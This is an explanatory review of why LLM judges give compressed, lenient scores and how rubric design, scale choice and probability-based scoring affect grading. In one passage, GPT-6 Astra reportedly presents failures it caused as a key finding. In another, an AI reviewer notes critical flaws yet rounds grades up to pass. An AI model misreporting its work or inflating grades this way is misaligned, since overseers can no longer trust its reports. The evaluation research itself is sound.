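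To rule out the possibility that most of those executives really did meet expectations, Rilke and Sliwka also told the model to give a 1 to the worst 20% of S&P 500 chief executives, a 2 to the next 20%, and so on. Following that instruction would have produced an average of 3.0. Instead, the model gave a 1 to 0.2% of the executives and a 2 to 3.4%, and the average rose to 3.57.

Rating five executives in one prompt spread the scores out, but mostly upward. The share in the lowest fifth reached only 0.8%, and the average rose by another 0.11.

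In another study, GPT-5 mini wrote applications for three entry-level jobs at five levels of quality, and a separate copy of the model graded them without knowing the intended levels. When it graded one at a time under the ordinary labels, it gave most of the worst applications a 2 or a 3. When it graded five at once and was told to put 20% at each level, it came close to doing so. Compared with grading one at a time under the same instructions, its scores fell by 0.49 on average, and their typical distance from the intended level shrank from 0.68 to 0.53. Grading several at once increased the spread in both studies, but it reduced leniency only for the applications.

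In a third study, the model rated people who had typed out text from 100 hard-to-read images, ten to a page. It saw each worker's result on one page, along with the average and standard deviation for all workers. This time it placed workers into fifths without leniency or crowding in the middle, even though it rated them one at a time. With the ordinary labels, it still gave 56.5% of them a 3. The statistics were enough to rank a worker, but they didn't define how good a performance has to be to exceed expectations.

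Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model rarely gives low marks because of its training text, since public writing about leaders tends to be favourable. They did not test this. One of their results also counts against simple imitation. The model's ratings followed the same pattern as the managers' ratings, but they did not respond to one of the motives behind that pattern. Human raters gave workers about 10 points more out of 100 when they knew the rating would determine a bonus, while the model's ratings didn't change.

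The same study points to uncertainty as another source of compression. A worker who got 3 of 10 images right on the visible page received a score of about 36 out of 100 from the model, not 30. That is a good estimate, because one page is a small sample and someone who does badly on it will probably do somewhat better on the others. For each extra percentage point on the visible page, the model raised its score by 0.525 points, which closely tracked the best linear prediction of the worker's true result. A grader who is unsure about quality minimizes its errors by staying near the average, so compression can be sensible. Uncertainty doesn't explain leniency, because a rater who knew nothing about the chief executives would do best to put them all in the middle fifth, for an average of 3.0.

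### Nothing to check the answer against

If uncertainty compresses scores, giving the judge more information should spread them out. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) provides a test of this. Four small judges (7 to 9 billion parameters) graded the correct answer and one wrong answer to each of 1,500 multiple-choice questions, on a scale from 1 (clearly false) to 5 (fully truthful). They graded every answer twice, once with and once without the correct answer in the prompt.

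| | Average for right answers | Average for wrong answers | Gap | Right answers that scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the correct answer | 3.91 | 2.32 | 1.59 | 73.3% |
| With the correct answer | 4.90 | 1.60 | 3.30 | 97.5% |

The gap was less than half as large when the judges weren't given the correct answer. A fixed preference for certain numbers or general leniency can't explain the difference, because the same judges scored the same answers in both conditions. Reference solutions had a similar effect on GPT-4 in Zheng and colleagues' small math test.

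The improvement is probably smaller in ordinary use. The correct responses in this test were the benchmarks' own reference answers, so a judge given the reference answer only had to check whether the two texts matched. A real response can be partly correct, or correct but worded differently. Stronger judges also have less to gain, because they can already answer more of the questions. Many prompts, such as the patient's question about insulin, have no single correct answer, though a detailed checklist can supply some of the information that a reference answer would.

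The averages also don't distinguish caution from error. A judge may cautiously give every doubtful answer a 3, or it may be confidently wrong about some of them, and both narrow the average gap between right and wrong answers. When the judges weren't given the correct answer, they scored over a quarter of the right answers 3 or less, which could reflect caution, error or both. The difference matters when comparing models, because a cautious judge may still score the better answer slightly higher, whereas a confidently wrong judge will score the worse one higher.

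### Faults that don't lower the grade

A judge can also identify a serious fault and still give a good score. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) propose replacing research papers with structured packages of files that link each claim to its experiments and record failed approaches. An AI reviewer grades each package from 1 to 5 on six qualities. To test the reviewer, they planted five kinds of flaw in each of 23 packages. One kind was a claim recommending an approach that the package's own record listed as a dead end.

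The reviewer found this contradiction in all 23 packages and labeled it critical in 22. In such cases, the rubric prescribes a 1 or a 2 for the relevant quality, with 1 reserved for a record that contradicts the claims. The reviewer gave all 22 packages a 3 or a 4 for that quality. It also reported an overall average for each package, and in 17 of the 23 it rounded the average up just enough to pass the acceptance threshold.

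In a comparison of two models, this would compress scores by raising the low ones. If model B recommends a dangerous dose and the judge notes the danger but still gives the answer a 7, B loses far fewer points than it should.

Liu and colleagues propose that the judge only list its findings and that a fixed rule turn the list into a grade, much as HealthBench's scoring rule already does. A fixed rule would prevent the convenient rounding, but it wouldn't help with faults the judge misses. The reviewer missed 18 of 23 planted experiments that were presented as supporting a nonexistent claim.

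It is unknown why the reviewer gave high grades despite the flaws it found. It may have weighed one bad claim against many acceptable ones, although the rubric called for a low score. Liu and colleagues designed the test to measure whether the reviewer detects flaws, and noticed the grading problem incidentally. They used a single reviewer and did not run a second version with grades computed from the findings, so they could not isolate the cause.

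### Earlier scores in the prompt

Other material in the prompt can change which score a judge favors. Some systems have a model revise its answer until a judge accepts it, and the judge may see the score from the previous round. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on 20 fixed texts, using a scale from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt presented the text as a revision and included an attempt number and an earlier score, which was actually a random number below 4.

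Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores in this condition. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. Model A's lead in the invented test was 0.15 on a longer scale. If the judge saw earlier scores for only one model's answers, that difference alone could change which model scored higher.

A ceiling could produce a drop like this, because a score that starts near 5 has more room to fall than to rise. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore looked at the 60 combinations of judge and text whose average score without the extra information was at least 3.0 and below 4.5. Scores fell in 50 of them, and the average drop across all 60 was 0.23 points. The ceiling may add to the drop but isn't enough to explain it.

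This effect is usually called anchoring, after experiments in which people's estimates move toward a number they have just seen. GPT-4.1 didn't always behave that way. On one piece of creative writing, its probability of giving a 5 fell from 93% to almost zero and its probability of giving a 4 rose to almost 100%, with little difference between earlier scores of 1.0 and 3.9. On a summary, though, its score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score. Perhaps any low score can act as a sign that the text has already failed once. The experiment can't separate the score's effect from that of the attempt number, which appeared with it. Telling GPT-4.1 to disregard the extra information didn't reduce the drop in its score for a summary, but did help when it sorted 219 items from messaging campaigns into three compliance categories. Without the warning, seeing a wrong earlier label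 cut its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, its accuracy was 74.4% whether or not it saw the label.

### How well the evidence supports each cause

Missing information has the best experimental support as a cause of compression. Scores for the same answers spread out when the judge was given the correct answer, and the executive and application studies found more spread when the model could compare several cases. The reversal experiment shows that numerals influence scores, but not that they pull scores toward the top. Seeing earlier scores also affects judges, but in these tests it lowered their scores, so it can't explain why scores cluster near the top when judges see no earlier scores.

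The evidence that alignment training crowds scores together is suggestive. Crowding increased after alignment in many of the tests, but the models were small and old, and the unaligned versions were already poor judges. It is plausible that judges learned managers' leniency from human writing, but nobody has tested this by varying the training text. Researchers have observed a gap between judges' findings and their grades, but have not tested an explanation for it.

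Inherited leniency is also hard to reconcile with the newer judges that scored student essays well below human raters. Missing information is more consistent with those results, because a judge that lacks information can compress its scores around a low average as easily as around a high one.

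## Telling a lenient judge from answers that deserve top marks

Scores bunched near the top of the scale suggest a failing judge only if the answers differ in what the rubric measures, an assumption people rarely state. If the answers don't differ, equal scores are correct, and a judge that spread them out would be reporting differences that don't exist.

Suppose 30 pupils take a 20-word spelling test and all get full marks. They may be equally good at spelling. Some may be able to spell much harder words than others, but the test included only easy ones. Or the teacher may have overlooked mistakes. The marks would be the same in all three cases, but the teacher marked badly only in the third.

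A judge's top scores may be due to the answers, the rubric or the judge itself. A team can investigate by changing one of these while keeping the other two fixed.

| Change | If the answers are equally good | If the rubric is too easy | If the judge overlooks faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant faults that the rubric penalizes in some top-scoring answers | Their scores fall | Their scores fall | Their scores barely move |
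| Add more demanding criteria | The models still tie | The models separate | The models may still tie |
| Have a stronger judge or an expert apply the same rubric | Scores stay high | Scores stay high | Faulty answers lose points |

Planting faults takes little effort, because the team knows what is wrong with each altered answer and doesn't need human grades. But the result only covers faults like the planted ones. Liu and colleagues' AI reviewer, for example, caught one kind of planted fault every time and mostly missed another. It also gave passable grades despite faults it had labeled critical, so the team needs to check the change in score as well as the judge's comments.

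### What saturation means

Researchers usually call a benchmark saturated when the best models all score near its maximum. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation more exactly, with two conditions. The top models' scores must be too close to distinguish statistically, and they must be approaching the benchmark's ceiling, which the paper infers from the best scores so far. If the top models are tied but well below that ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated rather than saturated, and the scores of better models may spread out again.

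Neither condition involves human performance, so models can all beat humans and still differ measurably from one another. Saturation is also not necessarily a fault, because if the benchmark is a valid test of some skill, the top models may have mastered it, like the pupils who could spell every word.

In the ranking by Flathers and colleagues, the top five models were statistically tied and the best scored 0.627. This looks like stagnation, though the room for improvement may be smaller than the gap between 0.627 and 1. If no realistic answer could meet every criterion, a checklist's practical ceiling may be well below 1, and nobody knows where it is until some answer gets close to it.

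To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues compare the best model's lead over the fifth-best with the random error in that lead. For a benchmark with *n* questions, where the two models answer fractions *s*₁ and *s*₅ correctly, they compute

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*]

and then the saturation index

*S* = exp(−*R*²)

The index is 1 if the two models tie exactly, and it approaches 0 as the lead grows relative to the error. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9.

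The formula divides by √*n*, whereas the standard formula for random error divides by *n*, which makes the error on a large benchmark very small. The benchmarks in the study ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and Akhtar and colleagues didn't want the largest ones to look unsaturated purely because of their size.

This choice can change a benchmark's rating from high saturation to very low. On a made-up benchmark of 1,000 questions, where the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88%, using √*n* gives an *R* of 0.53 and an index of 0.75, which counts as high saturation. Using *n* gives an *R* of 3.0 and an index of about 0.0001, which counts as very low. A lead of three standard errors would ordinarily be strong evidence that one model is better than the other on questions of this kind.

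Akhtar and colleagues report the same sensitivity in their own data. When they replaced √*n* with *n*, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band (of five), though they say most moved to a neighboring band. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

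With that caution, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, and 14 of those were in the very high band. Several results bear on rubric judging:

- Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as those with fixed choices, so asking for free text doesn't by itself keep a test useful.
- The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% of those under two years old to 54.5% of those over five, but the trend in the index was not statistically significant.
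- Benchmarks that experts had put together were less saturated than others of similar age.
- Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, although only four of the benchmarks did so.
- Larger benchmarks had lower saturation. Some of this is built in, because a larger *n* lowers the index even if the models' scores stay the same.

The index also covers only the first of the two conditions. It treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so five models tied at 40% can get as high an index as five tied at 99%. By this measure, the leading models score too close together on the 29 benchmarks, but may not have mastered them.

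Akhtar and colleagues warn that evaluations with a judge need a different estimate of error. The term *s*(1 − *s*) works for answers that are either correct or incorrect. Model A in the invented test averages 8.75 on a 1–10 scale, or 86% of the way from the lowest score to the highest. Treating 86% as the share of correct answers would imply that A's scores typically vary by about 3.1 points from prompt to prompt. A's scores are nearly all 8s and 9s, so they vary far less. The formula also leaves out the judge's inconsistency when it grades the same answer twice.

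An older measure, separability, is the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap. It was used to compare benchmarks in the work on Arena-Hard, a 2024 benchmark with a model judge. Separability depends on which models are in the pool. If most of them are far apart in ability, it can be high even when the best five, which buyers and developers usually care about most, are tied.

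### Rewriting the rubric

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewriting the rubric to find out why the top models are tied near the ceiling. The team replaces vague criteria with concrete ones, preferably things the judge can count, and grades again. If the models' scores separate, the old rubric was hiding a difference, but if they stay tied, the models may really be alike.

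The paper is mainly about emotional support, but its example of a successful rubric rewrite comes from a separate experiment in which models played fictional characters. The first rubric had three criteria, each scored from 1 to 5, and one was for how coherent and consistent the response was. A model playing a mildly introverted character gave a confident speech several paragraphs long, and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored it 5 out of 5 for coherence. The speech was fluent but out of character, and the criterion didn't specify whether to score fluency or consistency with the character.

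The second rubric split the three criteria into ten, including one on whether the behavior fitted the character. The judge then caught contradictions it had missed. But Huang and colleagues report that the scores of two strong models, Kimi K2 and its successor Kimi K2.5, now clustered at 4 and 5 on most criteria.

They therefore added five criteria on a 1–10 scale. For one, the judge starts at 10 and subtracts 2 points for every character trait the response contradicts and 1 for every missing trait. For another, it counts concrete proposals. Kimi K2.5 scored higher on all five.

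| | Ten criteria, 1–5 | Five added criteria, 1–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the models | 1.3 points | 3.0 points |
| Average gap divided by the top score (5 or 10) | 26% | 30% |
| Average gap divided by the range of the scale (4 or 9 points) | 32.5% | 33.3% |
| Largest gap | 1.67 points | 3.67 points |
| Largest gap divided by the range of the scale | 42% | 41% |

Huang and colleagues recognize that a longer scale makes gaps look bigger, so they report the increase in percentages, from 26% to 30%. But because scores start at 1, a 1–5 scale spans only 4 points and a 1–10 scale spans 9. Relative to those ranges, the average gap hardly grew and the largest gap shrank slightly.

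The experiment has other weaknesses as a test of rewriting. The five added criteria covered other qualities, such as depth of reasoning and tone, so the judge wasn't measuring the same qualities more precisely. The ten older criteria probably hadn't hit a ceiling, because the smallest gap on any of them was 1.16 points, and two scores between 4 and 5 can differ by at most 1. A larger gap alone also doesn't show that a rubric separates two models better, because the judge's error may have grown too.

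The example of the introverted character is better evidence, because the response got a top mark it didn't deserve under a vague criterion, and contradictions like the one in that response were caught with a more specific rubric.

### A ceiling that stayed

In the emotional-support study, the same judge rated conversations from 1 to 10 on nine qualities. Leading models averaged 9.60 for safety, which covers recognizing signs of a crisis and directing the person to professional help. Huang and colleagues conclude that these models really are similar on safety because their developers have all trained them heavily for it. If they are right, no rubric could separate the models on safety.

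The judge didn't give such high scores for everything, which supports this conclusion. The same models averaged 8.28 for restraint in giving advice, which means listening when the user wants to be heard and not rushing to solve the problem. A judge that was lenient across the board would have given very high scores there too.

The judge's scores for restraint also changed when the models' behavior changed. GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower on restraint than its predecessor, GPT-4.1, while the average over all nine qualities fell by only 0.32. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-5 to reflect the user's feelings and not to advise unless asked, its restraint score rose by 3.46 points to 9.32. With judges from two other developers, the improvement was only about half as large. This test is like planting a fault, except that the researchers made the answers better instead of worse.

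They don't report a comparable check for safety, so the judge's ability to distinguish replies by restraint is only indirect evidence that it can distinguish them by safety. The rewriting test doesn't settle the matter either, because the process that produced the emotional-support rubric dropped and added criteria but never reworded one. The safety criterion was already fairly concrete, so vagueness is less likely to be the cause. Still, a model that politely gives a hotline number and one that handles a crisis expertly could both satisfy it. A team could test the claim by using conversations in which the signs of danger are faint, including some replies that miss them, and having experienced counselors grade the same replies.

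Huang and colleagues use "structural" for two different kinds of ceiling, one where the models don't differ and one where the judge is too weak to apply even a well-written rubric. Their evidence for the second comes from 20 cases on which judges had disagreed most. After they rewrote the rubric to use counts instead of impressions, the typical disagreement between two strong judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, fell from 0.39 points to 0.06, and they agreed exactly on 19 of the 20 cases. The small Qwen2.5-7B barely improved, and its scores still varied by about 3.5 points.

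If the models are alike, a team should accept the tie or test them on harder material. If the judge is too weak to tell them apart, the tie is no evidence about the models, and the team needs a better judge. The 20 cases are also about agreement between judges, which doesn't show that the judges can separate models, since two judges that give every answer a 10 agree perfectly.

### Criteria that only catch bad answers

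Good answers may tie with excellent ones even when the rubric is concrete and the judge applies it correctly. The checklist for the woman starting insulin awards 7 points for safety monitoring instructions. The sample reply earned all 7 with brief advice on testing, signs of low blood sugar and glucose tablets. A better reply might also explain what reading counts as low, how many tablets to take and when to test again. It would earn the same 7 points, because they depend only on whether the reply includes instructions.

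Criteria like this are natural to write because an expert can easily list what a competent answer must contain. The list separates models well while many of them leave those things out, but not once they all include them. Listing what makes an answer excellent is harder, partly because two answers may be excellent in different ways.

A checklist full of easy criteria also produces scores that look compressed. Suppose it has ten criteria worth one point each, and every answer from both models meets the same eight. All the scores then lie between 0.8 and 1.0, although the judge has made no mistakes. Deleting those eight criteria would spread the scores from 0 to 1, but it would multiply both the gap between the models and the random error by five, so the team would be no surer which model is better. To be surer, the team would need to add criteria on which the answers differ.

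For the insulin question, the rubric writer could divide the 7 points for monitoring among separate criteria for saying when to test, what reading counts as low, and how to treat low blood sugar and when to test again. The sample reply would then lose points that the better reply kept. Monitoring would still be worth 7 points in total, so addressing the fear of needles would count for as much of the score as before.

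*RuACT* (2026), a paper about training models with rubrics, replaces the yes/no verdict on an existing criterion with a score between 0 and 1. It sampled eight answers to each medical question from a small model, Qwen3-4B, and called a criterion saturated when the answers already met it, so yes/no verdicts no longer separated them. Scoring the same answers between 0 and 1 revealed differences in quality. The paper recommends using the finer scores without changing the criterion's weight.

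A finer scale will produce some spread even if the answers are equally good, because the judge makes errors, as InternLM did when it broke ties almost at random on the longer scale. Before relying on the new differences, a team should check that people, or at least a second judge, put the answers in a similar order. (Comparing two top-scoring answers side by side may also recover a difference that separate scores miss.)

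Criteria that no answer meets are equally useless for comparing models. *RuACT* calls these unreachable, but they aren't always hard to meet. On 100 initially unreachable combinations of question and criterion, fresh answers met the criterion 1.13% of the time. When the researchers added the criterion to the prompt, that rose to 91.25%, compared with 3.38% when they added only generic instructions. The model could do what the rubric writer wanted but rarely did so without being told. So a demanding criterion may measure whether a model guesses what the writer had in mind, which matters only if users expect the same thing without asking for it.

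Choosing criteria because they separate models carries a similar risk. Huang and colleagues let an automated search propose new criteria, and scored each resulting rubric by multiplying four quantities: how well it separated models, how stable the scores were, how well it worked on a held-out topic and how little its criteria overlapped. A rubric that scored zero on any one of these therefore scored zero overall. But none of these quantities measures whether users care about the difference between the models. For example, a criterion that counted words could separate two models very reliably, but someone who knows the subject would still have to decide whether the longer answers were better.

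Writers can also raise the standard for the whole task. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video, and human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%.

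A standard this high leaves plenty of room at the top but can create a floor effect. When the index first came out, the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of projects, so every agent scored between 0 and 2.5%. A rubric with easy, moderate and hard criteria can separate models over a wider range of ability, but fewer of its criteria will help distinguish any particular pair.

### High on an index, short of the standard at work

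In a recent example from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, models that lead on benchmarks still fall short when people grade their work. Epoch combines results from many benchmarks into an overall index. It also gives models tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and people grade the output by the standard they apply to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

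Hong, Burnham and Bye found in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the rubric's items on average in the October 2026 round. The models' index scores were also close, at 164 for Fable and 166 for Astra. In November, Epoch tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none met the employee standard, including the two that topped the index.

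A place at the top of the index therefore didn't mean that a model could do Epoch's work unaided. But this doesn't show that a judge hit the ceiling, because the index and the hand grading covered different tasks, and a model can lead on one set of tasks and fall short on another. The October hand grades also tied, but at 65%, well below the maximum. To learn whether people notice differences that a model judge misses, Epoch would need to have both grade the same work with the same rubric.

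An overall score can also hide differences that cancel out. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee broke the October index down by subject. GPT-6 Astra led by two points overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Someone choosing a model to write code would learn more from the software scores than from the overall lead. Reporting only the average rubric score can likewise hide that one model is more accurate and the other is clearer.

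Epoch's grading also shows why two answers that meet the same number of criteria may differ in quality. Hong and colleagues suggest that some of the 65% came from easier rubric items. For instance, models could propose promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A write-up with this error would still meet a criterion such as "reports the main results" but would fail one such as "checks whether failures come from the setup".

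Models met Epoch's standard on one task, making a basic chart. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try, so Epoch removed the task from the evaluation and now partly automates that step in its daily work. If several models can do the same, they all deserve full marks from someone who needs an acceptable chart, though someone who needs the best possible chart would need a different rubric.

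## How many quality levels a judge can tell apart

Even when two answers differ in quality and the rubric covers the difference, a judge's scores may be too coarse to show it. A judge's resolution is the number of quality levels it can reliably tell apart, and the number of points on the scale sets only an upper limit. A judge that grades from 0 to 100 but only gives 60, 70, 75, 80, 85 or 90 can distinguish at most six levels.

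Random error further reduces the number of quality levels a judge can tell apart. Suppose a judge's scores run from 6 to 10, and repeated scores for the same answer have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.7, so two equally good answers will differ by more than 1.4 points about 5% of the time. A team that requires a gap of 1.4 points before treating two answers as different can fit only three levels between 6 and 10, such as 6, 7.4 and 8.8.

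Extra score values add resolution only if the judge uses them and they track quality. InternLM's extra verdicts on the 1–10 scale mostly didn't track quality, and GPT-5 mostly left the extra values unused. When Landesberg rounded GPT-5's 0–100 scores to 20 levels, the share of tied pairs rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%, and the scores were just as useful for choosing answers.

Low resolution matters less for averages over many prompts, where much of the random error cancels.

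### Longer scales

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six LLM judges score the same 150 items on three scales. The items came from six benchmarks, including MT-Bench and a test of sentence similarity. The intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average judge score (1 is perfect agreement) was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

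This doesn't show that judges do better with fewer levels, because everyone could use fractions on every scale, so a grader could make distinctions on 0–5 as fine as on 0–100. The human raters may also explain part of the dip on 0–10. The six male raters agreed with one another less on 0–10 (0.836) than on 0–5 (0.904) or 0–100 (0.898), while the judges agreed with one another slightly more. Agreement also wasn't always highest on 0–5. It was highest on 0–10 for MT-Bench and on 0–100 for sentence similarity, though with 25 items from each benchmark, some of these differences could be chance.

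Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, varied the number of levels on the rating scale. Ten reasoning models rated the sentiment of 501 sentences and the toxicity of 521 others. At least ten people had already rated each sentence from 1 to 7. The table shows how far the judges' scores, converted to the 1–7 scale, were from the average human rating.

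| Judge's scale | Average error, sentiment | Average error, toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7, whole numbers | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| −3 to 3, whole numbers | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| 0 to 1, two decimals | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 100, whole numbers | 0.33 | 0.54 |

The finer scales did better on both tasks, by about as much as one would expect from less rounding. An average human rating might be 4.3, which a judge limited to whole numbers can't match. Across both tasks, the average error was 0.43 on the 0–100 scale and 0.51 on the 1–7 scale. If the errors are roughly normally distributed, rounding the 0–100 scores to whole numbers on the 1–7 scale would raise their error to about 0.49. The judges could place a sentence somewhat more finely than seven levels allow, since the error would not have fallen if their extra digits had been noise.

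The scale from −3 to 3 also has seven levels, but judges using it overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect that the judges treated 0 as "neutral", when it was meant as the midpoint. A harmless sentence that scored 0 would convert to 4 out of 7.

The shortest scale, 0–5, did best in Li and colleagues' study, while the seven-point scales did worst in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's. These results are compatible because Li and colleagues' judges could give fractional scores such as 3.7, which avoided the rounding that hurt Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges. Letting judges make fine distinctions seems to help a little, but a wide range of numbers seems unnecessary. Neither study tested this directly by comparing whole numbers with fractions on the same range. The best scale also depended on the judge in both studies. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked in the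 top three of ten judges for sentiment on the seven-point scales, but between eighth and tenth on 0–100.

### Reading the judge's probabilities

A team can get finer scores without changing the scale, because a judge's single number hides how likely it was to give a different one. The method has four steps:

1. Tell the judge to output only a number.
2. Just before the model outputs the number, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Take the probabilities of the numbers on the scale.
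3. Divide each of them by their total, so that they add up to 1.
4. Multiply each number by its probability and add up the results.

The result is the expected score,

*E* = Σ *k* · *p*(*k*)

where *p*(*k*) is the probability of the score *k*. Suppose that for one answer the judge puts 60% on 8 and 40% on 9, and for another it puts 90% on 8 and 10% on 9. The expected scores are 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 9 = 8.4 and 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 9 = 8.1. If the software simply takes the most probable number, both answers get an 8.

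When a provider doesn't reveal the probabilities, a team can have the judge grade each answer many times and average the scores. That is expensive. In this example, each answer would need about 15 gradings before the gap of 0.3 reached twice its standard error.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether the decimals in expected scores are informative in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They took pairs of answers with a known preference and checked whether four judges scored the preferred answer higher, counting a tie as half right. The expected score was more accurate than the most probable score in 92 of 120 comparisons, though the comparisons overlap because they include both whole benchmarks and parts of them. When judges scored each answer in RewardBench's 2,985 pairs separately from 1 to 9, without giving an explanation, using the expected score instead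 of the most probable one raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and that of the small Llama 3.1 8B from 72.2% to 79.3%.

Nearly all of that gain came from ties. GPT-4o's most probable scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and on those pairs the expected score was 72% accurate, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Multiplying 17% by the extra 22 points gives 3.7 of the 4 points gained. The same calculation for Llama, which tied on 35% of pairs, gives 6.7 of its 7.1 points. So both judges' score distributions contained information about which answer was better even when their most probable scores were equal.

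Asking for scores on a finer scale did not work as well. When Wang and colleagues lengthened the scale from 9 points to 99, the accuracy of GPT-4o's most probable score fell from 84.0% to 81.7%, and ties became slightly more common. The accuracy of its expected score also fell slightly, to 86.7%, but was still higher than that of the most probable score on either scale.

Expected scores don't add to a judge's knowledge, and they don't remove the ceiling. If a judge is almost certain to give each of two answers a 10, their expected scores will be almost equal. An average can also hide how much the possible scores vary, since an 8.5 may come from a judge split evenly between 8 and 9 or between 7 and 10.

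### How written reasoning narrows the spread

Many prompts tell the judge to explain its reasoning before it gives a score. Once the judge has written that an answer is accurate but omits the dose and deserves an 8, it is almost certain to output that score. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution was typically about 0.8 points on the 1–9 scale without an explanation and about 0.3 with one. With an explanation, the expected score therefore differs little from the single score. The judge's scores may still vary between runs because it could write different explanations, but one run shows only one of them.

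For Llama 3.1 8B, the expected score was 72.7% accurate with an explanation and 79.3% without. GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed (87.4% and 88.0%), and explanations slightly improved the accuracy of its most probable score, from 84.0% to 85.1%. A team that wants explanations could average the expected scores from several runs, which would restore some of the spread, but Wang and colleagues did not try this. Their judges date from 2024 or earlier. Newer reasoning models write much longer chains of reasoning before they answer, so their final probability distributions may be even narrower.

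### The probability of "yes" and internal activations

Girrbach and colleagues tested the expected score alongside two other ways to get a continuous score from a judge. One is to ask whether the answer is good and use the probability that the judge says "yes". Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, define this score as

*p*(yes) / [*p*(yes) + *p*(no)]

so that any probability the model gives to other words drops out. The other way is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts quality from the judge's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally before it outputs a score.

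The table shows how often each method gave the preferred answer a higher score, averaged over ten benchmarks. Girrbach and colleagues broke ties between single scores at random.

| Judge | Single score, 1–10 | Expected score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
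| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

The expected score gained 4 to 6 points for three judges but lost 10 for Qwen3, whose probabilities were a poor guide to quality. Prometheus got 0%, where random scores would get about 50%, because it produced no usable probabilities. Its developers had trained it specifically for grading, and it did not follow the new instructions. Probes worked for both Qwen3 and Prometheus. A team should therefore test an expected score on answers with known preferences before relying on it.

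Probabilities of "yes" also have limited resolution, because most of them are close to 0 or 1. They can still rank two answers, since 0.998 is higher than 0.993, but the size of the gap means little. Girrbach and colleagues compared Phi-4's scores with 1–5 ratings by humans and GPT-4. The average correlation was 0.52 for its probability of "yes" and 0.59 for both its single score and its expected score.

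Stretching the ends of the scale keeps individual answers in the same order but can reverse the order of two models' averages. Suppose model A's answers to two prompts have probabilities of 0.999 and 0.60, and model B's have 0.90 and 0.90. B has the higher average, 0.90 to 0.80. After conversion to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), A has the higher average, 3.66 to 2.20. A team that compares models this way should choose the conversion before seeing the results and check it against human grades.

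Probes can find differences that the probability of "yes" misses, at least on familiar material. Gulati and Wunder had three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters judge their own answers to two sets of math problems, one at grade-school level and one harder. A human who checked only the lowest-scoring 5% of Gemma 3 12B's answers to the grade-school problems would find 48.7% of all the wrong answers if a probe did the scoring, and 26.3% if the probability of "yes" did. The probe did better in all six combinations of model and problem set, though in one case by only 1.3 percentage points.

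A probe trained on one problem set and used on the other was worse than the probability of "yes" at separating right answers from wrong ones in five of the six cases. The models' numerical precision and length limit changed along with the problems, so the change of problems may not be the only cause. A probe also needs thousands of answers already marked right or wrong, so it suits a team that grades the same kind of task repeatedly.

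### Choosing the best of several answers

Low resolution does the most harm when a judge must choose between individual answers. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to one prompt, and the user receives the one with the highest score. If several answers tie for the top score, the software picks one at random.

Landesberg measures what a judge contributes with

recovery = (*Q*judge − *Q*random) / (*Q*best − *Q*random)

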